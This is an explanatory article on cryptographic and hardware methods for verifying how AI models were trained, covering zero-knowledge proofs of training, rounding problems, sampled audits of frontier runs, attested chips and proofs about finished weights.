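Proof systems combine the equations into polynomials and compare these at random points, instead of having the verifier check each equation. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if there are about 2⁶¹ points to choose from, a false claim passes a single comparison with probability below 1 in 10¹⁷.

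The developer proves a statement of roughly this form: there are data and a seed that match the published commitments, and training on them with the specified code gives weights with commitment c. Because c is part of the statement, the proof refers to one particular model. Anyone who has the weights and the secret number used to compute c can recompute it and confirm that they hold that model.

To rule out a stolen model as the starting point, the statement must also require the starting weights to come from the seed.

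Such proofs can also solve the earlier problem of the secret seed in differential privacy. The developer can prove that the noise came from a committed secret and a later public draw, without revealing the noise. This takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system whose proofs of private training can take on the order of 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

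A cryptographic proof of training usually reveals the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof, or the program that checks it, contains a description of the method, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

### Arithmetic without rounding order

Proof systems typically do arithmetic in a finite field, where numbers are whole and wrap around at a large prime. Addition there is exact and associative, so 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1012 in any order. Machines that compute correctly therefore get the same sum however the additions are scheduled.

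GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, but to use a finite field, the developer has to convert them to fixed-point numbers, such as whole numbers of hundredths. A weight stored in hundredths never changes if every update is smaller than 0.005, whereas a floating-point weight close to zero could change by such small amounts. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this loss of precision as a problem for proofs about finished models too, along with the many constraints that nonlinear functions require.

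Running a finished model in the fixed-point arithmetic of a proof usually changes its output a little. During training, such differences can grow from step to step, so a developer who trained with ordinary GPU arithmetic can't expect to get the same weights by repeating the training in fixed-point arithmetic. The developer can instead train in the proof's arithmetic and release the resulting model.

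It is possible to prove the floating-point computation itself, but this takes many more constraints than finite-field arithmetic. To show that 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000 with three significant digits, the prover supplies the remainder, 4, and shows that it is less than half the gap of 10 between neighbouring representable numbers. Actual floating-point formats also need constraints to separate each number into sign, exponent and digits, align the exponents and settle ties. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints (plausibly 50 to 150), compared with about one in a finite field.

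Rounding also rules out a powerful shortcut. To check a matrix product C = AB in a finite field, the verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For square matrices with 16,384 rows, this takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing AB again. But rounding can make the test fail even when the GPU has worked as designed. Suppose A is a row of three ones, B is a column containing 1000, 4 and 4, and a GPU that rounds each result to three significant digits returns C = 1000. With r = 2, the right side is 2000. The left side adds 2000, 8 and 8, which gives 2010 and then 2020, so the two sides differ.

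*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) develops a proof system that tolerates rounding. It proves that a claimed output y is close to C(x), the exact result of running the computation C on the input x. The verifier accepts every honest proof in which y is within a small distance Δ₀ of C(x) and rejects, with high probability, every claim that is off by more than a larger distance Δ. A cheating prover could use the error permitted in each round to make a false claim slightly less wrong, until the remaining error looks like rounding. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the error limits in reverse order, starting from the last check.

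This method would suit a theorem about exact real numbers better than a proof of one particular rounding order does. But the precision shown to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, which is the number of operations that must run in sequence. If every layer of operations needed one more bit, a run with 80,957 steps and 100 such layers per step would need numbers of about eight million bits. Proving each step separately avoids this, but then every step has its own tolerance, and the errors can add up as they do in proof-of-learning. The method also covers only additions and multiplications, so a network's other functions would need approximations.

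### What existing proofs cost

Early research dealt with very simple models. Garg and colleagues introduced a protocol for logistic regression in 2023, and Liang and colleagues class it as a demonstration-level system. It already proved the full claim that a committed model resulted from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset.

A year later, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which handles an image network with 10 million weights. After each training step, Kaizen produces a proof that covers that step and all the earlier ones, so the proof doesn't get longer as training continues. The proof is 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds.

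Producing the proof is much slower. With batches of 16 images, Kaizen needs 15 minutes per training step, which is still 24 times faster than a general-purpose method. At that rate, one pass over the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 would take about 33 days.

Two other systems show how much the cost depends on what the developer proves:

| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Proving time per step |
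|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One step with a batch of 64 | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | All steps so far, with batches of 16 | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion, most of them fixed | About 250 seconds |

The zkDL figure comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* and the VeriLoRA figure from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The times aren't directly comparable, since the networks differ and Kaizen also has to combine the proofs of successive steps. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. All three systems use finite-field arithmetic.

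Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that, for the largest models, proofs would multiply the work of training by about 500,000. At that multiple, Open-1B's 27.8-day run would take around 38,000 years on the same cluster.

### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this estimate applies to the existing approach and that another design could reduce the slowdown of training to a few percent. Their proposal covers the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It works as follows:

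1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training step.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. A separate device hashes the messages between machines.
3. Once the developer can no longer change this record, an auditor chooses steps and individual numbers to check.
4. The developer reruns the chosen calculations and proves that the results match the published hashes and obey the rounding rules of floating-point arithmetic.

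For the last step, the developer uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program is public, but the architecture can stay secret because the same program checks any training step that fits the specification format.

The savings come mainly from sampling. At the scale of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, proving every entry in one matrix product could take 5 × 10¹³ constraints. The auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most

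0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

The sample provides little evidence about smaller changes. A result with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has 33.6 million entries, so the chance of checking one particular altered entry is about 0.014 percent. Kaizen's proof covers every operation of every step, whereas here the auditor gets strong statistical evidence against large deviations. As with a partial replay, that evidence supports the claim that the declared training produced exactly these weights but doesn't prove it.

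Even a sampled proof of one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed $100 million training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore suggest proving ten complete steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces, for roughly $326,000.

Sampling works better for claims about the size of a training run. Size matters because the EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as declared. Half the batches come from outside the committed dataset, so checking seven random inputs has a 1 − 2⁻⁷ (about 99 percent) chance of revealing the deception. If the developer adds only 10 percent more data, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance.

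### What has been demonstrated

The total slowdown of 2 to 10 percent is an estimate. The measured part is deterministic training, which the proposal needs because a proof of floating-point arithmetic has to follow the GPU's order of addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs, with and without determinism:

| Length of training texts | Slowdown from determinism |
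|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention. The test spread the model's weights over the GPUs without tensor parallelism. In a separate measurement of tensor-parallel communication, the deterministic settings reduced bandwidth for large messages by 64 to 89 percent. The paper proposes a custom all-reduce to avoid most of that loss.

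They estimate that hashing the intermediate results would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent overhead with an optimized kernel, or 1.6 to 3.3 percent with a simpler version. With the simpler version and the measured overhead of determinism, the total would be 3.2 to 11.5 percent, and the upper end of that range is slightly above the single-digit target.

The proof itself is further from completion. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They aim to do this for a transformer with a million weights, compared with Llama's 405 billion. They call this the riskiest part of the plan and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it failed. If the plan succeeds, they expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months.

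The constraints must also match each chip's order of addition and treatment of subnormal numbers, so engineers would currently have to write separate constraints for each type of GPU. If the constraints use the wrong order of addition, an honest developer's proof fails.

Silent data corruption could have the same effect. For a run of about 10 million GPU-hours, the proposal's estimate is between 100 and 1,000 corrupted results, based on rates from other large clusters. A chip that computed wrongly during training will probably give the correct answer when the developer reruns the step, so the new result won't match the published hash. The auditor then has to decide whether the mismatch was an accident or an attempt to hide something.

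The basic design doesn't include mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centers. Many leading models depend on at least one of these, so the proposal would need extensions before it could cover their whole development.

### Attested hardware

An attested chip contains a private key that the manufacturer put there or certified. Before the training program starts, the chip hashes it. The chip then runs the program in protected memory, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. At the end, it signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, the input data and the finished weights, together with a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the program and data hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents the developer from presenting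 an old statement as a new one.

Attested hardware links a model to a training run without repeating the run or proving its arithmetic. It also works when training is nondeterministic. If an engineer runs the same code twice and gets two different model files, the chip signs a separate statement for each. If the chip is trustworthy, its statement describes the path the program actually took, whereas an accepted training log shows only a path that could have led to the weights.

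The guarantee depends on the key staying secret and the protected memory working as intended. Someone who extracts the key can sign a statement for a run that never happened, and a manufacturer could do the same under pressure from its government. A chip with a hardware fault can also sign a wrong result without anyone tampering with it. Once verifiers learn that a key has leaked, they can reject later statements from that chip, but they can't tell whether earlier ones were genuine unless they know when the leak happened.

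The signature doesn't show that the program is correct, or how many other runs the developer discarded. The program could draw its seed from the chip's own random generator, which would stop the developer from choosing a favourable seed. The developer could still run the program 20 times and show only one statement. To prevent that, the chip would have to count its runs or publish each one, and the developer would have to use only that chip.

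Attesting a training run on a large cluster requires consistent statements from many machines. Each machine has to show that the gradients it received are the ones another attested machine sent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues studied the traffic between GPUs inside one machine and concluded that NVIDIA's current protected mode, Confidential Compute, lacks both the interface and the speed to hash that traffic continuously.

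They also object that a handful of companies own the designs of attested chips. They think an international agreement can't rest on trust in one company's supply chain. Chips built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. These are reasonable objections for a treaty between rival states, but they matter less to a customer who already trusts the manufacturer.

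Their proposal still requires some trust in hardware. Without an outside witness, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place on the cluster. The witness is either a device the auditor owns and attaches to the network, or a network card that attests its own software. The card is easier to install, but they consider it weaker against an attacker who can change its software or interfere with its production.

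### Proving the loss of a finished model

A developer can also prove something about the finished weights without proving how they were trained. Liang and colleagues' system does this for language models. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as the average loss on a text. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. Finally, the developer proves the committed model's loss on those texts.

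The same method can compare a model's loss on two groups of people, or measure its loss on a single document, where an unusually low value suggests that the model memorized it. If the auditor draws the texts at random, the result can be used in a test-set bound. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. The benchmarked operations, which leave out some parts of a complete proof, took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds per text, a test with 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours.

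The method that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training doesn't involve any training, so a model bought from a competitor would also pass. The proof covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole-number units, so someone still has to bound the difference between that copy and the released file.

### Proving that a model is near the best in its class

A low error on a test doesn't show that training was done well, because a better model might exist. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. A verifier with a limited supply of labelled examples questions an untrusted prover, and should accept a model h only if, with high probability,

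error(h) ≤ lowest error of any model in the class + ε.

Suppose a bank predicts that applicants with a credit score of at least t will repay a loan, and the developer proposes t = 600. Among all applicants, 6 percent score below 600 but would repay, and another 6 percent score 600 or more but would default, so the error is 12 percent. Any higher threshold still misjudges the first group, and any lower one still misjudges the second. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 6 percent, so the proposed one has at most twice the error of the best. The verifier only has to estimate the two percentages and doesn't need to search for a better threshold.

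The search for one threshold would be easy anyway, but Goldwasser and colleagues found a richer class in which verifying a model takes far fewer examples than learning one. They also studied functions that combine a few parities of binary inputs, where a parity records whether an odd number of chosen inputs are 1. For these functions, the prover needs the labels of inputs it selects, while the verifier needs only random examples. For another class, verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

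The learning problem must therefore have a structure, like the two groups of applicants, that lets the prover argue briefly against every competing model at once. Large language models have no obvious equivalent, since nobody knows the lowest error that their architecture could achieve. As with test-set bounds, the verifier's examples must also resemble the inputs the model receives in use.

### Proving that weights are near an optimum

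If the training loss has a single lowest point, the developer can prove that the weights are close to it. Suppose the curvature of the loss is at least μ in every direction, for some μ above zero. Then

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ / μ,

where F is the loss on all the training data and w* is its lowest point. In the one-weight network, the curvature is 8 and the gradient at w = 1.4 is −0.8. The weight must therefore be within 0.1 of the optimum, which is in fact 1.5.

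The prover has to calculate only one gradient over the whole dataset instead of proving thousands of training steps. The seed, the order of the data and the rounding no longer matter. Two honest runs with a gradient of this size end within 0.1 of the optimum, w*, and so within 0.2 of each other. A developer who trains 20 times and picks a favourite can't get a model far from the optimum either. A theorem about w* covers all these models if its margin is large enough.

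The proof still depends on the committed dataset. Removing one record from a large dataset usually moves the optimum only slightly, so the proof can show whether training used the record only if the permitted distance is smaller than that shift.

Logistic regression meets the curvature requirement if the developer adds a penalty for large weights, but deep networks generally don't. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should return 1 for an input of 1. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². When both weights are 0, the gradient is zero but the loss is 1, and many other pairs of weights give a loss of 0. For a deep network, a small gradient therefore shows that the next gradient step would barely change the weights, but not that they are near the best ones.
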